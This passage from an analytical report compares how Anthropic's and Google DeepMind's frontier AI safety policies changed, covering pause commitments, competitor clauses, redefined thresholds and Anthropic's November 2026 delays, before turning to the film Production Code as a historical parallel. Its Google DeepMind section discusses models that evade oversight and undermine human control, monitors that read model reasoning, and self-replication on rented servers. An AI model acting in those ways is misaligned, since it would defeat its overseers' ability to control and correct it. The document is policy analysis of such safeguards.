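In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it, and it grades its own progress. It has met some of the goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters, almost three months early.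 However, Anthropic only has to report a missed roadmap goal, whereas under the old policy a missed safeguard held up a model.

Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Unlike the old documents, these reports must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. Readers should learn more about the company's reasoning from these reports than from a statement that a model had met ASL-3.

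The policy requires outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see nearly everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic can also commission reviews voluntarily, and it began pilots before any were required.

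### One model under both policies

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses the automated research threshold, but the company needs another nine months to build protection against theft by foreign governments. It wants to sell the model and use it to develop the next one.

Under version 2.2, by default, Anthropic could do neither. The policy gave a procedure for ASL-3, the highest level it had defined in detail. Anthropic could use interim measures, such as keeping the model's files on an isolated network, if they gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. If no such measure was good enough, it had to withdraw the model or delete the files, and it could not train an equally capable model until the security was ready. Higher levels would presumably have worked similarly, but Anthropic had not decided what safeguards they needed.

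Under the 3.x versions, the answer depends on an appendix about competitors.

| Where rivals stand | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, with clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Pause, or use equivalent interim measures | Delay until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Level or ahead, with strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | The same | Delay until Anthropic's protection matches theirs |
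| Level or ahead, and at least one of them cannot make that argument | The same, unless Anthropic chose to lower its requirements | No duty to delay |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's duty to wait therefore depends on the least careful competitor far more than on whether competitors are level with Anthropic or ahead of it. If three competitors have such models and two have excellent safeguards, the third's weaker safeguards still release Anthropic from that duty.

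The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it could show that its protection was good enough. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of its rivals, or strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. Companies keep their security and their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. When it can't tell, it uses its best judgement, and the policy has no default rule that it should wait.

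Some checks still apply in the bottom row. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must get approval from the board and the trust, and publish what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to seek regulation. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything in the meantime.

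The two delay clauses cover only highly capable models. Neither clause applies to a model that helps expert teams make a novel biological weapon but cannot automate research, regardless of Anthropic's position relative to its rivals.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause commitment

Anthropic credited the old policy with several achievements. To comply with ASL-3, the company had developed accurate filters for dangerous biology content, and it had found the whole standard affordable. It attributed the policy's problems at higher safety levels to several causes.

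One problem was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not prove that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. The company had applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but the uncertain evidence gave it a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to do the same.

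Another was that no single firm could provide the highest safeguards. The research institute RAND describes a security level called SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to provide this kind of help by the time it mattered, but it wrote that political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little support in the federal government.

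Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That decision is the best thing about version 3.0, because readers now know which safeguards Anthropic expects to deliver and which it doesn't.

Competition makes the argument much stronger. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader assumed an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a less careful company does it first. Under those assumptions, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely if it gives that company the lead.

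This conclusion depends on how long the pause would last. The old commitment required Anthropic to stop only until the safeguards were ready. In a delay of a few months, Anthropic might lose some customers without anyone else gaining control of the technology. But if the missing safeguard is SL5, the pause could last for years, and then the conclusion applies in full. Perhaps Anthropic could therefore have kept the pause for safeguards it could build by itself and exempted only those that needed a government's help.

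On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower AI research threshold, though it still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Although a critic could see this as abolishing a rule just before it applied, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misalignment, and it was already publishing similar reports voluntarily. The more demanding requirements were attached to higher levels, and Anthropic openly said that it was restructuring the policy before reaching them.

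### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Defenders of version 3.0 reply that Anthropic had never promised to pause under all circumstances. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the 2.x versions, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Holden Karnofsky relied on caveats like these when he defended the new policy.

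The defenders are right on the literal question, but the footnote also weakens their case. If Anthropic already had an exception for reckless competitors, it did not need to abolish the pause to deal with one. It could have waited for such a competitor to appear and then used the exception. Anthropic concedes in Version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's own description of the old promise also supports the company's critics. The introduction to version 3.0 says that the previous policy committed the company to bringing its models' risks down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have understood the promise that way. Few of them would have expected a footnote to outweigh the main text.

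Critics also argue that the commitment to pause was useful because it told employees, customers and other companies what Anthropic would do when it had strong reasons not to pause, and that withdrawing it as those circumstances approached removed most of its value. Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, and there is no public evidence that it trained or released a model in breach of the clause. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it, though the difference may not matter much to someone who joined the company because of the promise.

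### Redefined thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic will seek internal feedback on risk reports, where it had promised feedback from separate reviewers | A model that could replace all its researchers now also meets the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 (29 April) | No change listed | The trust can request an outside review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
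| 3.3 (26 May) | A model must substitute for scarce experts in making novel weapons, where significant help used to be enough | Weapons on the scale of COVID-19 now count, where they used to have to be far worse |
| 3.4 (8 July) | The automated research threshold requires faster progress, and a risk report may leave out its last 30 days | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public risk report |

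Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two changed thresholds among the policy revisions since the previous report. The threshold for novel weapons became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. This test is clearer and more demanding than the old wording, "significantly help". A model that helped a team a good deal but left it still needing the specialist might have met the old threshold, but would not meet the new one. However, the weapon no longer has to be far more destructive than COVID-19, so the threshold now covers a model that could replace a specialist in designing a pathogen about as bad as COVID-19.

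The threshold for automated AI research changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress, and twice as much research effort does not usually produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) used the second meaning and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the yearly gains multiply, the result is a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement. AI also had to be a plausible cause of the doubling. A doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips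 would not count.

Version 3.1 compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to the research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen before AI contributed much. The actual rate must now be double each of these rates. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

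Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year in their best period before AI helped much. Computing power then becomes scarce, and without AI's help the models would now improve by only 4 points a year. With it, they improve by 9. Because this is more than double 4, the company could meet the threshold in version 3.1. It would fall well short of the threshold in version 3.4, which would require 20 points a year.

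Anthropic openly explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. A company whose progress is steady or slowing has not reached that point. This definition is coherent, but it excludes the invented case, which still seems dangerous. AI already does more than half the work behind that company's progress, so people understand and control less of the research than they used to. If the shortage of computing power ended, progress could accelerate quickly, and the company would have had no warning from this threshold.

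### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic decided within about four months that it had met the harder version. In early November, it had warned in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended filing of 10 November, in which the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

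This was a cautious use of the policy, since the words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to wait for firmer evidence. But it was not especially early, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The determination did not trigger an automatic pause. If version 3.4 was still in force, as seems likely, the determination had three main consequences. Anthropic had to carry out the measures in its plan for this threshold, most of which were already under way. Outside review could become compulsory for its next risk report, due by February 2027. And the delay clauses in the competitor appendix could now apply.

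The second and third consequences are less certain than they look, because both depend on Anthropic having a highly capable model (or, for the appendix, being about to have one), while the determination was about the company's rate of progress. Zinner notes that in the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the newly released model had not met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The determination and this judgement can both be true, so Anthropic could be past the threshold while none of its released models counts as highly capable. The policy does not explain what happens to the duty of outside review in that case.

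The delay clauses probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything, because it would be hard to have clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up, or strong evidence that every rival had contained the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have called for safeguards stronger than ASL-3 before Anthropic trained more models capable of causing it. That version worded the threshold differently, so Anthropic might not have concluded that the threshold had been crossed. If Anthropic had concluded that, the default would have been to pause that training.

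### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic did announce a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined a proposal for legislation with an account of what the company had already done. Several news reports ran the measures together, but there were four, each with its own purpose:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.
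- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, mainly so that the company could improve the security of the model's files and the quality of its alignment.
- It began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

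The six weeks that appeared in most headlines refer to pretraining. Amodei gave no length for the pause in releases.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but moving so many people would be a disruptive way to disguise a normal gap between training runs.

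Almost everything Anthropic has published suggests that its leadership chose these delays at its own discretion. Amodei called the measures voluntary and unilateral and hoped to formalise them over time, which would be unnecessary if the policy already required them. In the passage on pretraining that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

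The text of version 3.4 supports the same conclusion. It sets no standard of security or alignment that a model must meet before pretraining begins. It has no threshold for cyberattack, so it could not have required a delay to improve filters against hacking. For known biological weapons, it requires filters at least as robust as the company's first generation, while Amodei was describing a higher standard for newer models. The closest passage to a requirement to pause is in the competitor appendix, where Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. The company may therefore pause in those cases but is not obliged to.

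The policy may still have influenced the decision. The industry recommendations for automated research include much stronger protection of a model's files, and Anthropic used the delay to work on that protection, in the same month that it declared the threshold met. If Anthropic had never written those recommendations, it might have known less about what to fix. But they were still only recommendations, and Anthropic chose when to act on them.

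The practical difference will be in how the pauses end. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that a required safeguard was in place before resuming. In November, it said it would postpone pretraining further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it published no criteria for satisfactory progress. It could also resume early without amending or violating its policy.

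In February, Anthropic wrote that a developer that paused alone could lose its influence and leave the world less safe. In November it accepted a delay that Amodei called very substantial in so close a race. OpenAI had paused some of its own work three times since the summer, which probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company may be able to withstand a pause of weeks even when it could not withstand a pause of years.

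Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. Amodei proposed that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next, and Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this hopelessly inadequate for a process that might run through several generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

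## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped some dangers from their frameworks as they revised them, while Google DeepMind mostly added them. Its Frontier Safety Framework first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It now also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and models that undermine human control. But over the same four versions, Google DeepMind weakened its wording on pauses and allowed itself to measure its safeguards against those of its rivals.

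### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented version 1.0 as preparation for risks that models at the time could not pose. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and planned early warning tests to flag a model before it reached one. It aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025. On 4 February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI* reported that the company had used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, so by its own account it met its target.

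| Clause | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same | The same, with a lower threshold added |
| Cyberattack | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold | One threshold |
| Self-replication | Tracked, as "autonomy" | Removed | None | None |
| Manipulation | None | None | Added as exploratory | Still exploratory |
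| Misalignment | Possible future addition | Exploratory | "Illustrative only" | Regular assessments once a model reaches the threshold |
| Security for a model past the weapons threshold | Not yet assigned | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| If safeguards are not ready | "Would put on hold" further work, or add other protocols | Response "may involve" a hold | No such sentence | No such sentence |

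Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of danger than it did in 2024, but each version has seven thresholds in total because the company removed or merged some as it added others.

The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) expanded the biology category to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system will purposefully undermine human control. Google DeepMind had named both areas as possible additions in version 1.0.

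It also removed the autonomy category, which had covered models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented computers. A footnote gives two reasons: the new section on misalignment covered most of the danger, and deliberate misuse of such a model called for no special safeguards on its release. The first reason is only partly convincing, because the new thresholds measured whether a model could understand its situation and evade oversight. A model might copy itself across rented servers on a criminal's instructions without being able to evade Google's oversight.

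The footnote does not mention that Version 2.0 also dropped a separate threshold for models that help experts develop new biological threats. Version 2.0 replaced both of Version 1.0's biology thresholds with one about helping a "low-resourced actor". Version 3.0 extended that threshold to medium-resourced actors, but a well-funded team of scientists still seems to fall outside it.

### Manipulation and misalignment

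Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably follow. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the category put the company's research on manipulation into practice. The European code of practice for AI developers also lists this risk, so the research may not have been the only reason.

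Google DeepMind saw much the same difficulty with manipulation that OpenAI's criteria had raised, which is that the harm comes slowly and society has ways to defend itself. For that reason it did not require very expensive security for a model capable of manipulation, but it kept the category in its framework. That seems a better response to uncertainty than leaving the category out, since the company still has to run the tests.

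Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes separate threat models for manipulation and a separate assessment of it against the threshold. That assessment is longer than those for weapons or cyberattack. Length is weak evidence of quality, but a category labelled "exploratory" can evidently still lead to real work.

Google's approach to misalignment changed less directly. Version 2.0 described two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. As a safeguard, Version 2.0 proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitor no longer works.

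Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept both levels but called them illustrative and attached no conditions for accepting the risk. It also called monitoring a possible safeguard, whereas version 2.0 had called it an effective one. But it tightened the rules for models that accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind would now review the safety case before using such a model at large scale internally, as well as before releasing it.

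Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added requirements for dealing with misalignment. It introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers weapons, and the other, named Stealth and Situational Awareness, reuses the first misalignment level almost word for word. Once a model reaches the second, Google must periodically assess the danger, including from high-risk uses by its own staff, and add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

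The ability moved to a lower class of threshold but acquired stricter duties, which is an improvement overall given that the higher class had been only an illustration. But the change also removed the second level, so no threshold now marks the point at which monitoring is no longer sufficient. Google DeepMind had written in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term. The company's assessments may still consider whether a model could get around its safeguards.

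*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the lower thresholds but finds them poorly defined. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the boundary between them. The analysis also objects that outsiders cannot tell which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth threshold.

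### A higher security standard

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended protection for the files of models that reach the critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. The standard rose from level 2 on RAND's five-level scale to Security Level 2+, which is Google's own addition to the scale. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These include a dedicated insider-threat team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

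This is a clear tightening. It contrasts with Anthropic's revision of May 2025, under which the ASL-3 standard does not have to stop sophisticated insiders. However, Google lists only measures that its standard "may include", and the standard is not aimed at foreign intelligence services. On cyberattacks, Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal the model. It argues that defenders would also benefit from automation, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

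Version 3.1 was still the newest edition that Google DeepMind listed in late September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

### How the pause commitment faded

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols". Google promised to do one or the other. The second option was less strict, because Google could run more precise tests instead of stopping, provided that it kept the model from crossing a critical threshold without the right security.

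Version 2.0 replaced the promise of a hold with a statement that a response plan "may involve" one. Version 3.0 deleted that statement, and version 3.1 did not restore it.

Google can still block a release under version 3.1 of its framework, because a model that has reached a threshold may go to outside users only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. The conditions for continuing development are looser. The main one is adequate security for the model's files, and filters and monitoring are not required. The framework no longer describes what Google will do with a partly trained model if that security is missing.

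The rules on when to test have also loosened in one respect. Under version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, the later training that refines a model. In version 2.0, it promised only to test regularly. Version 3.0 tied tests to releases. Google would assess each new frontier model, and later versions if they had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, later versions need assessing only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

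The extra condition has a sensible purpose, since fully assessing every small update would waste the testers' time. But Google now has to judge, before running an assessment, whether the result might change its mind. It may run lighter tests to help it decide, though it does not promise to.

### When AI research counts as accelerated

Google DeepMind has twice rewritten its threshold for models that accelerate AI research. In version 1.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, a model met it if it had substantially sped up AI progress or could do so, for example by doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate. From version 3.0 on, a model meets it if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates.

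The current threshold no longer includes numbers, which leaves more to judgement. The change of tense may matter more because, read literally, the threshold now applies only after the acceleration has happened, when the company has already been using the model for some time. Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen.

Google's alert thresholds are a partial answer, since they are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Google also argues that it can learn a good deal from its own rate of progress, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

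Responsibility for these judgements has become harder to trace. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including its AGI Safety Council. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to the "appropriate" governance body. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but the GovAI team member points out that it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

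One small edit went the other way. Version 3.0 said a risk would be acceptable "if, for example" the listed conditions were met. Version 3.1 removed "for example", so the conditions are no longer only illustrations.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. In version 2.0, it added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This competitor clause covered almost the entire document, and version 1.0 had nothing like it.

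Version 3.0 replaced the sentence with a narrower clause about competitors in the rules for accepting risk. A model's files must have the recommended level of security, unless Google judges that a lower level is adequate. It may do so if, for example, its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar abilities or risks. Version 3.1 kept this clause.

Suppose Google trains a model past the critical threshold for weapons while its security is at level 2, below the 2+ it recommended to everyone. If a competitor already has a similar model, also at level 2, Google could judge its own security adequate and continue. The higher standard is therefore least binding when another company has ignored it. If a third company protected its model at level 3, the text would not specify which of the two Google had to match.

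Rivals' models also affect release decisions. When Google assesses whether people could misuse a model, it may consider that a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, since releasing another would add less risk. It does not list this factor for models that accelerate AI research.

OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter as written, since it requires a public announcement and better protection than the rival's. Google only has to match the security of other models, and its clause doesn't require it to tell the public that it has relied on the comparison.

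The reasoning behind the clause is respectable. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem, where one company's protection is worth much less if others do not provide it. A thief who can steal an equally capable model elsewhere gains little from breaking into Google. This holds only while the models are equally capable. If Google's is the most capable, securing it is valuable whatever other companies do.

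### The list that Google dropped

On the day that Google DeepMind published version 2.0, Google also rewrote its AI Principles, an older code covering all of the company's work on AI. Since 2018, Google's *AI Principles* had included a list of four applications that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
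- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The list came out of protests by Google employees against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. After several employees resigned, Google let the contract lapse and published the principles.

The 2025 version has no such list. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Those commitments roughly preserve the first and last items of the old list. Google dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance and now weighs such projects case by case.

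Google gave its reasons in the same post that announced version 2.0 of the framework. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published common standards, and that countries were competing for AI leadership. Google believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. These are reasons to work with democratic governments on defence, but they explain much less about why Google removed the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Google did not mention in the post that it had removed either ban.

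U.S. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch (2025) complained about that omission in a letter to Google's chief executive. They asked why the company had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing weapons. EPIC, a privacy group, treated the change as a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025).

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came two weeks after President Trump took office. He had quickly rescinded the previous administration's order requiring AI safety practices. The timing fits the idea that companies loosen their promises when the threat of regulation recedes, but Google attributed the change to competition, which was increasing at the same time.

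In 2026, Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, according to Fortune (2026), but this time the leadership did not give way. Terms that broad would have been hard to reconcile with the old list, though it would not have ruled out all military work.

Google's two codes moved in different directions partly because they do different jobs. The framework deals with what criminals or the model itself might do with a dangerous ability. It does not restrict which lawful customers Google serves, and it leaves risks outside its scope to the AI Principles. The codes also constrain Google at different times. A new category in the framework requires tests now, but it requires expensive safeguards only if a model crosses the threshold. The ban on weapons ruled out some contracts immediately.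 The growing list of categories in the framework is therefore not evidence that Google had become more willing to turn down business.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published their frameworks later. Both signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR (2025) cited Meta's framework in the March edition of its survey and also listed xAI's by December. These listings show that both companies published a framework, but not whether either met the February deadline or later weakened its commitments.

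## The film Production Code and the Comics Code: how banned subjects were removed

AI safety frameworks are only three years old, so they cannot show what happens to a voluntary code over decades. American film studios had such a code from 1930 to 1968, and American comic book publishers had one from 1954 to 2011. Both codes were largely lists of forbidden subjects, so it is easy to see when the industries removed a subject and what had happened shortly before. Unlike AI frameworks, these codes restricted what people could say and show, and many people were glad when they were loosened.

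### How the film code worked

The studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, partly to keep governments from censoring films. Several states and cities already had censorship boards, and the studios feared a national one. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, describes the next four years as a typical cartel problem. Every studio benefited if films in general looked respectable, but each could sell more tickets by making a racier film than its rivals. After the Depression cut weekly attendance from about 80 million to 55 million, the studios made racier films. A studio that disputed a ruling under the Code could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios, who usually took its side because they might need the same favour later.

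In 1933 the Catholic Church founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid films that the Church condemned. A boycott in Philadelphia cut takings at neighbourhood theatres by 15 to 20 percent. The studios' trade association responded in 1934 by enforcing the code properly, while leaving its text almost unchanged. A new office, the Production Code Administration, read scripts before filming, reviewed the finished films and gave a seal to those that passed. A member that released a film without a seal faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, which rarely granted them.

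The studios' theatres did more to enforce the code than the fine did. The five largest companies owned only about 20 percent of American theatres, but those theatres brought in 50 to 80 percent of the revenue, and they would not show a film without a seal. A US government monograph, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), counted 2,800 theatres under the large companies' control and concluded that an expensive independent film would fail financially as soon as the office refused it a seal. From 1944 a foreword to the code described the system as "purely voluntary", which was legally true, but a producer who stayed out lost most of the market.

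### What weakened the code

In 1938 the federal government sued the studios for fixing prices and monopolising the film business, and in 1948 the Supreme Court upheld the finding against them. The Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* explains that the five companies with theatres had to give up either the theatres or their distribution businesses. The case removed the Production Code's main means of enforcement, although it was not about the code, because a theatre chain with no studio has much less reason to turn away a profitable film to protect the studios' reputation.

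The threat of government censorship also receded. In 1951 New York withdrew its licence for *The Miracle*, an Italian film, because it considered the film "sacrilegious". In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covers films and that a state may not ban one for being sacrilegious. The justices left open whether a carefully written law could censor obscene films. Their ruling limited only governments, so the studios remained free to censor themselves. But the studios had accepted the code largely to avoid government censorship, which was now less likely.

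Meanwhile, television was drawing audiences away from cinemas. Weekly attendance had halved by the mid-1950s, according to Koppes, and foreign films, which were often franker, took a growing share of the market. Studios needed to offer adults something they could not watch at home, which was difficult under a code meant to make every film suitable for all ages.

### The first films without a seal

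Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* was a mild comedy whose characters talk openly about virginity and seduction. The code office refused it a seal, but United Artists released it anyway in 1953. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, from the film channel's website, notes that no major Hollywood studio had done this before. An advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953) put its takings at more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks, from over 3,300 theatres. The distributor had reason to exaggerate, but the trade paper Harrison's Reports (1954) gave a similar count of theatres.

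RKO tried the same thing that December with *The French Line*, a musical starring Jane Russell. The office had objected to her costume and a dance. The film took $57,000 in its first six days at one theatre in St. Louis, a house record according to the Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1954). But this time the association imposed the $25,000 fine, according to the trade paper Motion Picture Herald. Several large theatre chains also refused to show the film without a seal in early 1954, even though the 1948 ruling had allowed theatres to ignore the code. One of them was RKO's own former chain, by then a separate company (Motion Picture Daily, *RKO Theatres Joins In Shunning 'Line'*).

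### The Man with the Golden Arm

Drug addiction was a more serious subject, and the rule on it had already changed twice. The 1930 code banned any portrayal of the illegal drug trade. According to *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website that dates each clause, the association relaxed this ban in 1946 to allow films about the trade as long as they did not arouse curiosity about drugs or show their use in detail. It restored the ban in 1951.

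In 1950 a producer submitted a script based on Nelson Algren's novel *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a card dealer addicted to morphine. Joseph Breen, who ran the code office, advised him to drop the project because the code prohibited showing addiction. The looser wording was in force at the time, so relaxing the written rule did not necessarily make the office more lenient.

Preminger bought the rights in 1955 and made the film with United Artists. TCM's *The Man with the Golden Arm* describes what followed, using trade papers and the code office's files. The contract let United Artists withdraw if the film did not get a seal, but after seeing a rough cut the company decided to release it with or without one. It had reportedly invested $1 million, forty times the possible fine of $25,000. The fine had not changed since 1934, while consumer prices had roughly doubled.

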